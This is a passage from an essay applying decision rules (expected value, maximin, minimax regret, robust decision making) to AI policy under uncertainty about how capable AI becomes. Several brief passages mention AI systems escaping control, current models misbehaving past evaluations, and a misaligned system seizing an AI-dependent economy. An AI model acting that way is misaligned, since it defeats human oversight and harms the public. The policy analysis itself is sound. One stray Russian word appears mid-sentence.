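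| Risk removed each year | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

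Long delays make sense only if the starting risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. Waiting achieves little if safety improves very slowly, and a short delay is enough if it improves very fast. A ceiling on the benefits also changes how long to wait. If the starting risk is 20% and falls by 10% each year, the formula gives a delay of almost 11 years with a ceiling of 60 years, compared with 8.1 months at 1,400 years.

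Other assumptions move the results less. With a starting risk of 50% and 10% removed each year, the basic delay is 9.4 years. It rises to 11.3 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. It falls to 6.7 years if life after the launch is also twice as good, and rises to 8.4 years if, in addition, extra years are worth less to people who already expect many.

The later versions separate the time before AGI exists from any pause between building it and deploying it. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. He sums up his conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that it can be worth reaching AGI sooner to get to this stage, then pausing before deployment. For many starting risks, the best pause lasts months or a few years.

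He also adds safety tests. The developers do not know the risk at the start and consider seven values from 1% to 99% equally likely. They test the system each time their work has reduced its risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk of catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing each test. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, instead of setting a fixed launch date. The tests raise expected value for the same reason the study of the ceiling does, and only if the developers are willing to act on the results.

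Bostrom does not present this as a policy recommendation. A pause could come too early and discredit later pauses, push development into secret or military projects, or become permanent. Old and sick people have more to gain from an early launch than young and healthy people, so no single date is best for everyone.

### The objection that only existing people count

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today and focuses on their well-being more than on what they want. Many people care whether humanity has a future, and Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a requirement Bostrom's paper does not discuss.

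The result depends on counting only existing people. For someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival, the relevant harm of delay is the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime, which is much smaller than the 2.5% of people who die each year. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year, an invented figure. By the same reasoning, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to 0.001/(0.001 + r). If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, this threshold is about 0.9% instead of 18.6%. From a starting risk of 20%, the wait grows from 8.1 months to about 29 years.

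Counting expected years of life also ignores how those years are distributed among people. In a footnote, Bostrom lets x stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A launch certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then pass the test, since 0.04 × 1,400 = 56 years, which is more than 40.

Bostrom has replied to critics that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more complex ethics, and that philosophers learn something by working out what each part implies. He adds that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. The view also has serious philosophical supporters. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* argues against it but acknowledges that a growing number of philosophers now accept that one may create a person with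 a barely good life instead of a different person with a wonderful one, a consequence once considered the view's most serious flaw.

This reply justifies doing the calculation, but not using 97% as a guide to acceptable risk. A government that gives even modest weight to future generations, or to its citizens' wish that humanity survive, needs a different calculation.

### Probabilities without a reference class

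Narayanan and Kapoor reject the use of probabilities of AI catastrophe in policy. They recognise two ways to ground a probability. An insurer can count past car accidents, which form a *reference class* of similar events, and a poker player can calculate the odds from a precise model of the game. AI risk has neither a reference class nor a precise model, so estimates rest on personal judgment, and forecasters often differ by factors of ten or more. The same objection applies to p in the worked example.

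Defenders of expected value can answer that a choice implies a probability even if the government refuses to state one. A government that chooses Spread on these payoffs is acting as if p were below 0.23, and it would do better to say so and let others challenge the number. This reply works only against people who already accept expected value, because a government could choose Spread for other reasons, such as respect for liberty, or by a rule that uses no probabilities.

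Another answer is that the method can work with a rough estimate of p. The government needs to know only whether p is below 0.23, above 0.34 or in between. If every defensible estimate is above 0.5, the formula gives the same policy whether p is 0.6 or 0.9. But if defensible estimates run from 0.05 to 0.8, the formula gives a different policy at each end, and averaging the estimates into one number hides this. Some philosophers would keep the whole range, as an *imprecise credence*.

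Defenders also point out that people can score personal judgments. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the forecaster behind the blog Planned Obsolescence made predictions about AI in January and scored ten of them five months before the year ended. By early March, the forecast for METR's time horizon looked too conservative. *AI 2027* has also been scored. According to the technology company Apolo, a self-assessment in February 2026 found that the quantities forecast for 2025 had moved at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. By November, Mowshowitz judged progress to be several months ahead of the scenario.

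Such scoring makes forecasters accountable, but the scores so far are a reason for modesty. According to 80,000 Hours, many experts came to expect AGI later than they had a year before, then reversed themselves within months. The scored forecasts also concern what AI will do next year, and success at that does not show that someone can judge whether AI could defeat a country's institutions in ten years.

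Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of a better-grounded probability. In early 2025 astronomers estimated that the asteroid YR4 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. They gave a probability because they didn't know its orbit precisely, and further measurements settled the question. More research could also reduce the uncertainty about the ceiling. But the astronomers had a reliable model of orbits, so they knew which measurements to take and how far each should move the estimate. AI researchers have no such model, which makes both p and the value of a study hard to defend in public.

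### Small credences and vast stakes

Expected value also lets a very unlikely outcome decide the choice if its payoff is large enough. Suppose the government decides that human survival is at stake and multiplies the high-ceiling payoffs of Restrict and Spread by 100, to +6,000 and −8,000. Prepare's high-ceiling payoff becomes 0.45 × 6,000 − 2 = +2,698. Spread is then best only when p is below about 0.3%, and Restrict is best when p is above about 0.54%. An official who is 99% sure of a low ceiling should therefore restrict, even though doing so will almost certainly harm competition in that official's view.

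Bostrom famously wrote in 2013 that reducing the risk of human extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. Häggström, who shares Bostrom's concern about extinction, wrote in 2016 that he was extremely uneasy about politicians taking this claim literally.

The same arithmetic can support the opposite policy. Suppose a successful launch has a 10% chance of raising life expectancy to 1,400 years and a 90% chance of raising it to 60. The average is 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 60 = 194 years, so Bostrom's inequality allows a risk of up to 1 − 40/194, or 79%. The small chance of a very large benefit removes most of the caution that the 60-year figure supported. The result therefore favors whichever side includes the larger outcome, and the other side can reverse it by adding a larger one.

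Defenders of expected value can deny that the probabilities in AI policy are small. Three of the AI 2027 authors put strong AGI within ten years at more than one in two, so taking it seriously doesn't depend on a one-in-a-million chance. Defenders can also say that ignoring small chances would be worse, since sensible people insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen. Or they can limit how fast value grows with the size of an outcome, as Bostrom does when he makes each extra year of life worth a little less than the last. His mild limit barely changes his results, while a strict one would greatly reduce how much vast stakes count. Choosing the limit is a value judgment that evidence about AI can't settle.

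The reply about probabilities is convincing for the original payoffs. The choice there depends on whether p is closer to 0.2 or 0.4, and the results of 2026 could reasonably move someone's estimate from one to the other. The reply fails when the payoffs are a hundred times larger, because the choice then depends on whether p is 0.3% or 0.6%, and no study the government could commission would distinguish between those values.

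## Choosing without probabilities: worst case and greatest regret

A government may refuse to put a number on p, its credence in a high ceiling, because its ministers cannot agree on one or because they regard every estimate as guesswork. It can still use the payoff table, because two decision rules from around 1950 require only the options, the possible ceilings and the payoffs.

### Maximin: the best worst case

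*Maximin*, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in a 1950 book, picks the option whose worst payoff is best. If w(c, s) is the value of option c in state s, the rule solves:

max over c of [min over s of w(c, s)]

In the worked example, the worst payoffs are −20 for Restrict, −80 for Spread, −2 for Prepare and 0 for Do nothing, so maximin picks Do nothing. No value of p gives that option the highest expected value. Maximin compares only the worst payoffs, so it rejects Prepare over a possible loss of 2 points, even though Prepare could gain 25.

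This result depends heavily on using doing nothing as the baseline. Suppose the government instead scores how good the world would be, and a high ceiling with no new policy would leave the world 100 points worse off than a low one. Every payoff in the high-ceiling column then falls by 100. The worst payoffs become −40 for Restrict, −75 for Prepare, −100 for Do nothing and −180 for Spread, so maximin picks Restrict. In general, maximin picks Do nothing if the gap between the two worlds is less than 2 points, Prepare if it is between 2 and 45, and Restrict if it is above 45.

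So the answer depends on a quantity that none of the policies can change. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe the same problem in energy planning. A planner who used the rule to decide how many power stations Britain needs would have to estimate the cost of a national hydrogen network, even though the power stations do not affect that cost.

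Maximin is also extremely pessimistic. If every option does terribly in one state, maximin picks the one that does very slightly less terribly there, however much that option gives up in the other states. Anderson and Zachary show that the rule matches the behaviour of someone who maximises expected utility with unlimited aversion to risk, and who therefore chooses based on the worst state even if its probability is tiny.

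### Minimax regret: the smallest possible shortfall

As Dominitz and Manski recount, Leonard Savage criticised this pessimism in a 1951 review of Wald's book and suggested judging each option against what was achievable in the same state. An option's *regret* in a state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available there:

regret of c in s = [max over d of w(d, s)] − w(c, s)

*Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the example, the best available payoff is +30 under a low ceiling and +60 under a high one.

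| Option | Regret, low ceiling | Regret, high ceiling | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Restrict | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Spread | 0 | 140 | 140 |
| Prepare | 32 | 35 | 35 |
| Do nothing | 30 | 60 | 60 |

The rule picks Prepare, which is not the best option under either ceiling but is never more than 35 points below the best. Lowering every option's score by 100 points in the high-ceiling world would not change this choice, because the gaps between the options would stay the same.

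Manski uses medical treatments to show how the two rules differ. Suppose treatment A saves between 40% and 60% of patients and treatment B between 35% and 95% (the figures are invented), and nobody can narrow the ranges. Maximin picks A because its worst case is better. But A's survival rate could be as much as 55 percentage points lower than B's, while B's could be at most 25 points lower than A's, so minimax regret picks B. In this type of problem, maximin compares the bottoms of the ranges, while minimax regret compares their midpoints.

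A choice need not imply any probabilities, though defenders of expected value often say it does. Anderson and Zachary give a counterexample with three scenarios. Option X costs 4, 3 and 3 in them, option Y costs 0, 5 and 2, and option Z costs 5, 0 and 0. Minimax regret picks X, whose largest regret is 4, against 5 for each of the others. Yet no set of probabilities for the three scenarios gives X the lowest expected cost, so a government that chose X would not be acting as if it held implicit probabilities. Critics can fairly reply that it would have picked an option that nobody with definite beliefs would want.

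Dropping probabilities does not remove the problem of vast stakes, and may make it worse. If the high-ceiling payoffs of Restrict and Spread are a hundred times larger, Prepare's largest regret is 6,000 − 2,698 = 3,302, while Restrict's is still 50, so under minimax regret the government should restrict. Under expected value, a credence of one in a million would have overturned that result, but minimax regret doesn't use credences. Each listed state counts in full, so judging which states are credible enough to list partly replaces assigning probabilities. Anderson and Zachary think planners often swap arbitrary probabilities for an equally arbitrary handful of scenarios. As a compromise, they suggest that the planner name a few core scenarios, attach extreme variants to each, and claim only that a variant is less likely than its core.

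### How an unchosen option changes the choice

Suppose someone proposes a fifth option, *Halt*, an indefinite ban on training any model more capable than today's. Its invented payoffs are −60 under a low ceiling and +120 under a high one. The best available payoff under a high ceiling rises from 60 to 120, and so does every other option's regret there:

| Option | Regret, low ceiling | Regret, high ceiling | Largest regret |
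|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Restrict | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Spread | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Prepare | 32 | 95 | 95 |
| Do nothing | 30 | 120 | 120 |
| Halt | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The government switches from Prepare to Restrict, although it does not choose Halt and nothing about Prepare or Restrict has changed. Any high-ceiling payoff for Halt between 75 and 150 causes this switch.

Prepare's original win was just as fragile. Suppose the government removes Spread from the four options because parliament would never fund it. The best payoff under a low ceiling drops from 30 to 0, and the largest regrets become 20 for Restrict, 35 for Prepare and 60 for Do nothing, so the government should now choose Restrict. Restrict also beats each of the other three options in a two-way comparison. Prepare wins among all four only because Spread, which has by far the largest regret, is on the list.

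Under maximin, unlike minimax regret, adding or removing options never changes how the others rank, because an option's worst payoff doesn't depend on what else is available. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) makes the same point about a close relative of maximin that uses a range of probabilities. A single ranking can therefore represent that rule, whereas minimax regret needs a separate statement of what to choose from each possible list of options.

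This lets advocates manipulate the result. A supporter of open models could propose abolishing every existing restriction on AI, with payoffs of +150 and −100. Adding this proposal to the original four options raises the largest regret to 150 for Do nothing, 152 for Prepare and 170 for Restrict. The proposal's own largest regret is 160, while Spread's stays at 140, so Spread wins. Anderson and Zachary prove that someone free to invent an extra option can make any existing option win if that option is the sole best in at least one scenario. Their concern is practical, since Britain's National Grid has used the rule every year to decide which network reinforcements to start. Measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one prevents this particular manipulation.

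### The case against, and Manski's reply

Minimax regret lacks a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Under this property, a government that would not choose Restrict from a short list should not choose it after more options are added. The statistician Herman Chernoff thought in 1954 that any reasonable rule must have this property, and many decision theorists agree.

Critics also object that with three or more states, pairwise choices by minimax regret can form a cycle. Suppose three policies have payoffs of (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) under low, middle and high ceilings. The второй policy beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. The rule can also give different answers depending on whether one ministry or two make the decisions. Suppose a licence and an export control would each cause a loss of 3 if AI proves harmless and prevent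 a loss of 4 if AI proves harmful. Two ministries deciding separately would each adopt their measure. A single ministry deciding on both would adopt only one, because its greatest regret would be 6 if it adopted both and 4 if it adopted one. This example comes from Anderson and Zachary, who did not apply it to AI. Maximin can also give one ministry and two ministries different answers.

Anderson and Zachary prove that if a rule depends on regrets in a reasonably smooth way, has at least three options to choose from and satisfies independence, it amounts to maximising expected value with some set of probabilities. This is because changing a third option can raise two options' regrets in one state by the same amount. Independence requires that such a change never alter which of the two is preferable, so the rule can use only the differences between their regrets. It has to add up those differences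 with a fixed weight for each state, and these weights work exactly like probabilities.

The economist Jörg Stoye answered in 2011 with eight axioms that together imply minimax regret. Two are weaker forms of independence. One covers options whose outcome is the same in every state. Under the other, which matters more in practice, a new option that is not itself chosen cannot change the choice if, in each state, some existing option is at least as good. For example, if a policy worth −10 and +20 were added to the example, Prepare would still be chosen. Only options that would be best under some ceiling can change the result, so officials should check whether those options are feasible. According to *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013), Stoye's characterisation of the version without probabilities also needs an axiom called Symmetry, which in effect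 forbids treating one state as more likely than another.

Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, rejects the demand for independence. A farmer choosing between corn, soy and leaving the land fallow wants a good result from those three options, so how the farmer would have chosen from a different list is irrelevant. Manski calls this principle *respect for actuality* and objects that Chernoff never showed that minimax regret makes anyone worse off. On this view, the only requirement on everyone is to avoid dominated options, so any undominated choice is rational, including one that maximises expected value.

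This defence works well when nature fixes the list of options, as it roughly does for the farmer. It is much weaker in AI policy, where the parties disagree about which options belong on the list. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) judge that a treaty banning frontier AI development has no realistic chance of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe. Even if two officials agree about everything Prepare and Restrict would do, one who accepts that judgement will leave Halt off the list and choose Prepare, while one who thinks a ban is barely possible will keep Halt on the list and choose Restrict.

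Deciding which options to compare is even harder when choices are made over time. If a government could have halted AI last year but no longer can, should it still measure today's options against the halt? *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) studies which options belong in the comparison once earlier choices have ruled some out. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) sets out extra axioms for a version of minimax regret that remains consistent as information arrives. One of these axioms restores independence for part of the problem.

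### When more data cannot settle the question

Manski's positive case for minimax regret starts from an *identification problem*, a gap in knowledge that more data of the same kind cannot close. Dominitz and Manski give the example of a US election poll from May 2024, in which fewer than 1.4% of the people approached replied. Of those who did, 54.4% supported Donald Trump. If one assumes nothing about the others, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%, and calling a million more people with the same response rate would barely narrow the range. Pollsters get a single figure by assuming that people who don't answer resemble people who do.

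The capability ceiling raises a similar problem, because nobody has data on systems more capable than those that exist, and further tests of today's models won't supply it. To estimate the ceiling, an analyst must assume something about how the trend continues, and stronger assumptions give more precise but less believable conclusions. Manski would have the analyst keep every state that the evidence and believable assumptions allow, then choose the policy whose largest regret across those states is smallest.

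Manski criticizes the alternative of accepting one hypothesis and acting on it. Medical researchers often do this with a statistical test that retains the standard treatment unless the evidence against it is strong. By convention, they allow a 5% chance of wrongly adopting the new treatment and a 10–20% chance of wrongly rejecting it. Manski sees no reason for these figures, or for ignoring how much harm each error does. Regret accounts for both the probability of an error and the loss it causes, because it is the product of the two.

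Suppose the government uses the study of the ceiling from the worked example, which is right 80% of the time, and commits to choosing Spread if the study reports a low ceiling and Restrict if it reports a high one. If the ceiling is low, the government will wrongly restrict 20% of the time, for an expected regret of 0.2 × 50 = 10. If the ceiling is high, it will wrongly spread 20% of the time, for an expected regret of 0.2 × 140 = 28. The larger of these, 28, is lower than Prepare's greatest regret of 35, so the government should follow the study. If the study's accuracy were below 75%, the government should ignore it and prepare. The government needs an estimate of the study's accuracy to make this choice, but it doesn't need a credence in a high ceiling.

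Dominitz and Manski also apply decision theory to claims about superintelligence. They ask whether AI will outperform people at problems with missing data, but they do not rank AI policies. They treat intelligence largely as the ability to draw up a realistic list of possible states. They find that machine-learning methods mostly fill gaps by assuming that missing cases resemble observed ones, as pollsters do. They therefore see no sign that the current approach to AI will surpass humans at these problems, though they allow that a new one might.

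The argument gives some support to a ceiling near human level for one class of problems. The mathematical results of 2026 do not refute it, because a proof does not depend on data that could be missing. But the argument is weak evidence about whether AI could defeat the institutions that would try to stop it. An attacker who lacks data can often collect some, and needs only to guess better than the defenders, who lack the same data.

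### A full application: one hundred climate models

Climate economists have applied minimax regret on a scale that AI strategists might copy. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) used integrated assessment models in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. These models link the economy to the climate and weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. Experts disagree about both the numbers in the models and their structure. In *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, Cai (2025) separates uncertainty about fixed parameters, such as how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, from uncertainty about future scenarios and about the model's form.

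Rennels and colleagues built 100 model structures by combining five projections of population, growth and emissions with two climate models, two sets of assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of economic damage. They calculated the best path of emissions cuts for each structure, then tested all 100 paths in all 100 structures. Within each structure they averaged over uncertain parameters using probabilities, as usual, but they assigned no probabilities to the structures themselves. A path's regret in a given structure was the difference in welfare between that path and the best path for that structure.

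The minimax-regret path, the one whose largest regret is smallest, eliminates net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. About 80% of the candidate paths take longer. Giving all 100 structures equal probability and maximising expected welfare instead produces a path that reaches net zero nearly thirty years later. Peak warming under the minimax-regret path averages 2.2°C and does not exceed 2.6°C in any structure. Across all 10,000 combinations, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches as much as 5°C.

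The two methods differ because emitting too much carbon causes more regret than emitting too little. An excess of about 500 billion tonnes causes, on average, four times as much regret as a shortfall of the same size, and the largest regret is fifteen times as great. Most of the extreme cases involve a damage estimate in which warming permanently slows economic growth, so the result is sensitive to whether that estimate should be included. A second test, in which the team minimised average regret instead of the largest regret, offers some reassurance. The chosen path still reached zero in 2050, so a single extreme structure does not explain the date.

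The design also reduces the problem of arbitrary lists of policies. Rennels and colleagues calculated the best path for every structure and measured regret against those paths, rather than against whichever policies had been proposed.

An AI equivalent would need several rival models of each part of the problem: how far and how fast capability grows, how hard alignment is, how well restrictions work, and how much harm results from misuse, loss of control or concentrated power. Combining three ceilings on capability, two speeds of growth, two levels of difficulty for alignment and three for enforcement would already give 36 model structures. The analysis would also need a common measure of welfare and policies described precisely enough for a computer to search for the best one. Climate researchers can at least check their models against a temperature record, but Rennels and colleagues still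 found few usable models of the cost of cutting emissions. AI strategy lacks a credible estimate of damage, and without one, results from the 36 structures would rest mostly on guesses.

A direct copy would also leave out learning, because the climate paths are fixed at the start, even if policymakers later discover which structure is right. In the AI example, nearly all of Prepare's value comes from being able to restrict later, so an AI version would have to include policies that respond to evidence.

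### The precautionary principle

Lawyers and regulators usually encounter worst-case reasoning as the *precautionary principle*. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) explains in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that its strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a possible risk and calls for regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Winter and Bullock think this version would forbid transformative AI for the foreseeable future, since no revolutionary technology can be proved safe. The European Union uses a milder version that weighs the drawbacks of regulating against the drawbacks of not regulating. Winter and Bullock say this milder version underlies the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act.

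The strong principle resembles maximin, but applies it only to the worst that a new technology could do, not to the worst that a ban could do. Sunstein objects in *The Paralyzing Principle* that every option carries risks, so a regulator who took the principle seriously would have to forbid them all, including doing nothing. The worked example supports this objection, since Restrict, Spread and Prepare can each do harm, and doing nothing could leave the country exposed to a high ceiling.

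A narrower version is less vulnerable to this objection. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) defends precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. It argues partly that people may underrate the expected value of very large losses, and that politicians put off measures whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. The rest of the argument concerns *Knightian uncertainty*, in which people can list the outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. *Laws of Fear* connects Knightian uncertainty to maximin, which it presents as especially important for extremely bad outcomes.

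Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for most regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being, but attractive under a few conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. His *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) names AI among the problems where probabilities may be unavailable, and describes eliminating the worst case as a temptation.

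For AI, the main difficulty is that restriction may also carry catastrophic risks. Winter and Bullock point out that research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states if democracies restricted it. Powerful AI in the right hands might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and a richer society can spend more on avoiding disasters. They accept the logic that a small chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit, but doubt that the risks of AI are "more infinite" than the benefits. The principle gives no way to choose between options that could each lead to catastrophe.

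A supporter of precaution can reply that the two options are not equivalent, even though both could end in catastrophe. An AI system that escapes control would cause the disaster itself, whereas a restriction leads to disaster only if a pandemic or a war also occurs and AI would have prevented it. Restrictions are also easier to reverse than releases, because a government cannot recall a released model. A treaty that also binds authoritarian states would answer the point about foreign research, if governments could negotiate and enforce one.

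The reply is persuasive, particularly about released models, although Winter and Bullock warn that regulations are harder to undo than people expect. But it depends on the claim that one route to catastrophe is shorter and more likely than another. Anyone who makes that claim is estimating probabilities, if only roughly, and can no longer defend precaution by saying that probabilities can't be estimated.

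## Testing options across many futures

Expected value and minimax regret both start from a single payoff table, and any number in it could be wrong. Restrict's +60 under a high ceiling, for instance, rests on an 80% chance that containment works. Suppose enforcement is weak and the chance is only 30%. Restrict is then worth 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × (−20) = +10 under a high ceiling. Prepare keeps 45% of that and loses 2 for the preparations, which leaves +2.5. The regrets change too:

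| Option | Regret, low ceiling | Regret, high ceiling | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Restrict | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Spread | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Prepare | 32 | 7.5 | 32 |
| Do nothing | 30 | 10 | 30 |

Minimax regret now selects Do nothing instead of Prepare, a change that occurs when the chance of successful containment falls below 52%. A minister who used this rule to defend Prepare was therefore also assuming that restrictions would probably work, even though using the rule doesn't require assigning a probability to a high ceiling.

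A *stress test* involves changing an assumption to see whether a choice is still a good one. An official can do this by hand when only one number is in doubt, but AI policy has dozens of doubtful numbers, and the worst failures may come when two or three of them are wrong at once.

### How Robust Decision Making works

Analysts usually ask people to agree on how likely each future is, then rank the options. *Robust Decision Making* reverses the order. Analysts test the options in hundreds or thousands of futures first, and discuss probabilities at the end, if at all. RAND, the American policy research institute that developed the method, uses it for water supply, energy and coastal protection. The work goes in a loop:

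1. The parties list their options, their goals and whatever they are unsure about. They also agree on what would count as an acceptable result.
2. Analysts build a model that links actions to outcomes, and generate many futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. They run every option in every future.
4. They search the results for the conditions that separate an option's failures from its successes.
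5. They revise the option to cope with those conditions and test it again.

A *robust option* does acceptably well in all or nearly all of the futures considered, though it may not be the best in any of them.

Climate researchers used an early form of the method to compare a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, both together, and neither. Their model had thirty uncertain inputs, such as how quickly new technologies get cheaper and how much damage warming does. They generated 1,611 futures that all reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000 but whose emissions differed by up to a factor of ten by the middle of this century. The tax alone did best where warming did little damage and firms adopted new technology readily, but the combination did only slightly worse there and did better elsewhere. The researchers then had a computer search the assumptions they had not yet examined,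 and it found no future that would overturn this result.

Those researchers could discard any future whose model failed to reproduce fifty years of data. AI strategists have no comparable record for systems more capable than today's, so they would have to keep many futures that better data might rule out.

### Finding where an option fails

The worked example is small enough to illustrate the loop. Suppose the government is unsure of two things besides the ceiling. Containment may have an 80%, 50% or 30% chance of working, depending on how well it is enforced. If the government prepares now and restricts later, it may keep 75%, 45% or 15% of the benefit of restriction, depending on how early the warning comes. Combining the two possible ceilings with three levels of enforcement and three of warning gives 18 futures. The ministers agree that an option is acceptable in a future if its regret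 there is at most 40 points.

Prepare is acceptable in 17 of the 18 futures, Do nothing in 15, and Restrict and Spread in 9 each. Prepare's regret under a low ceiling is always 32. Under a high ceiling it varies:

| Chance that containment works | Early warning | Middling warning | Late warning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 17 | 35 | 53 |
| 50% | 9.5 | 18.5 | 27.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 7.5 | 10.5 |

The only failure, at 53, combines strong enforcement with a late warning. A late warning does a lot of harm when restrictions would have worked, but little when they would have failed anyway.

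So the government should improve the warning. Suppose it requires developers to report large training runs from the start. This raises the cost of preparation from 2 to 4, but it also raises the share of the benefit the government keeps in the worst case from 15% to 45%. Prepare's payoff in the failing future rises from 7 to 0.45 × 60 − 4 = 23, which is 37 points below Restrict's. The revised option is acceptable in all 18 futures.

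That success depends on a threshold the ministers chose. If they had set it at 30 points instead of 40, the original Prepare would have been acceptable in only 7 futures, while Do nothing would still have been acceptable in 15. Preparation adds 2 points under a low ceiling, which would have been enough to put Prepare above the threshold in nine futures.

Counting futures also implicitly treats each one as equally likely. Nine of the 18 futures have a low ceiling, and each of the four options has the same result in all nine, because enforcement and warnings matter only under a high ceiling. If an analyst lists the low ceiling once, there are ten futures, and Restrict is acceptable in nine of them. That ties it with Prepare, although only the list has changed. I would trust the method to show where a policy fails, but not a count reported as a score.

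### Signposts and planned changes of course

The revised Prepare is a simple *adaptive pathway*, a plan that sets out in advance when the government will change its policy and what it will do next. Dutch water planners developed the approach for rivers and coasts. In one of their teaching examples, dry summers leave a river too shallow for ships. The authorities begin with light dredging, track how often the water runs low, and switch to deeper dredging or smaller ships if this happens more often. The measure they track is called a *signpost*, and the value at which they act is called a *trigger*.

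A trigger has to allow for the time it takes to act. Suppose a licensing law takes 18 months to pass and enforce, and the AI ability that worries the government doubles every four months. The ability would grow about 23-fold in those 18 months, so the government would have to start the process when AI had reached one twenty-third of the dangerous level. Few parliaments would restrict an industry over models that weak. If officials have already drafted the law and hired the inspectors, the delay might shrink to six months. The ability then grows only 2.8-fold, so the government can wait until AI is about a third of the way to the dangerous level. Much of the value of preparing is that the government can decide later, with better information.

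Choosing a signpost is harder for AI than for managing a river. Catastrophes come too late to serve as signposts, and benchmark scores may be a poor measure of power in the real world. Successful attacks on realistic networks whose defenders also have AI would be a better signpost. In their joint statement in Asterisk, the two camps called for measures that would distinguish between their predicted futures in advance, and said they were working on some together.

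The government also has to be able to see the signpost, and its other AI policies can make that easier or harder. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to judge every AI policy partly by the evidence it would produce. They note that open models make it easier for outsiders to study risks, while closed models may make it easier to monitor how people use AI.

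Even a well-chosen trigger binds nobody. A future government could look at the signpost, dislike what the plan requires and move the trigger.

### Measures meant to help under either ceiling

Some measures may not need a trigger at all. Narayanan and Kapoor sort proposals for resilience into four groups, and describe the first three as "no regret" policies that help whatever AI becomes:

- **Protecting society in general.** This includes the free press, fair labour markets and other foundations of democracy.
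- **Building the capacity to respond.** Examples are research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, international cooperation and public understanding of AI.
- **Direct protections.** These include early warning systems, defences against known risks, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, incident reporting, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
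- **Spreading power and access.** Governments would promote competition, partly through open models, make AI widely available for defence and divide oversight among several regulators.

They concede that the fourth group could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend it for now, with caution.

A *no-regret measure* in this sense is one that people expect to help whichever ceiling is true. It can still have high regret in Savage's sense, because a different measure might have helped far more.

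The border between the third and fourth groups is also less clear than it looks. Paying defenders to adopt AI is in the third group, while making AI widely available for defence is in the fourth. Under a high ceiling, both could put untrustworthy systems inside the networks they are supposed to protect. Whether either is safe depends on what the systems are allowed to do. A model that reports software flaws to an engineer is much less dangerous than one that can rewrite the network unsupervised.

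The AI 2027 authors accepted a good deal of this agenda in November 2025. The joint statement contains six policy positions, which fare differently under the two ceilings:

| Agreed position | Low ceiling | High ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Fund alignment research and develop other controls | Helps | Helps, if the work succeeds in time |
| Keep current AI from controlling critical systems on its own | Helps now, may become costly | Helps |
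| Require transparency, audits and reporting | Helps | Helps, if someone acts on the findings |
| Build technical expertise in government | Helps | Helps |
| Spread AI through the economy | Helps | Could help or harm |
| Watch for a secret intelligence explosion | Mostly just cheap | Helps |

Both camps agree that current models already misbehave in ways that evaluations miss, so alignment research passes the test. They disagree about how far other controls could compensate if alignment research fails.

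The ban on autonomous control covers areas such as nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions. It has little downside while AI is unreliable. If AI stays near human level but becomes very dependable, the ban could start to block useful automation, so a government should review it. Even AI 2027 suggests that it may eventually make sense to hand over important decisions to systems rigorously shown to be safe.

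Watching for a secret intelligence explosion may have some use even if AI capabilities have a low ceiling. The camps also want companies to publish their safety incidents, evaluation results and control methods, and that information would help governments regulate ordinary products.

Spreading AI through the economy is the weakest candidate for the list. The camps call it "generally good", partly because wide use teaches people what AI can and cannot do, and they say they do not want to force AI into everything. But if AI capabilities have a high ceiling, an economy that cannot run without AI gives a misaligned system more to seize and makes it more expensive to switch off. Spreading AI is close to no-regret only if governments also enforce the ban on autonomous control.

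### Writing the policy into a story

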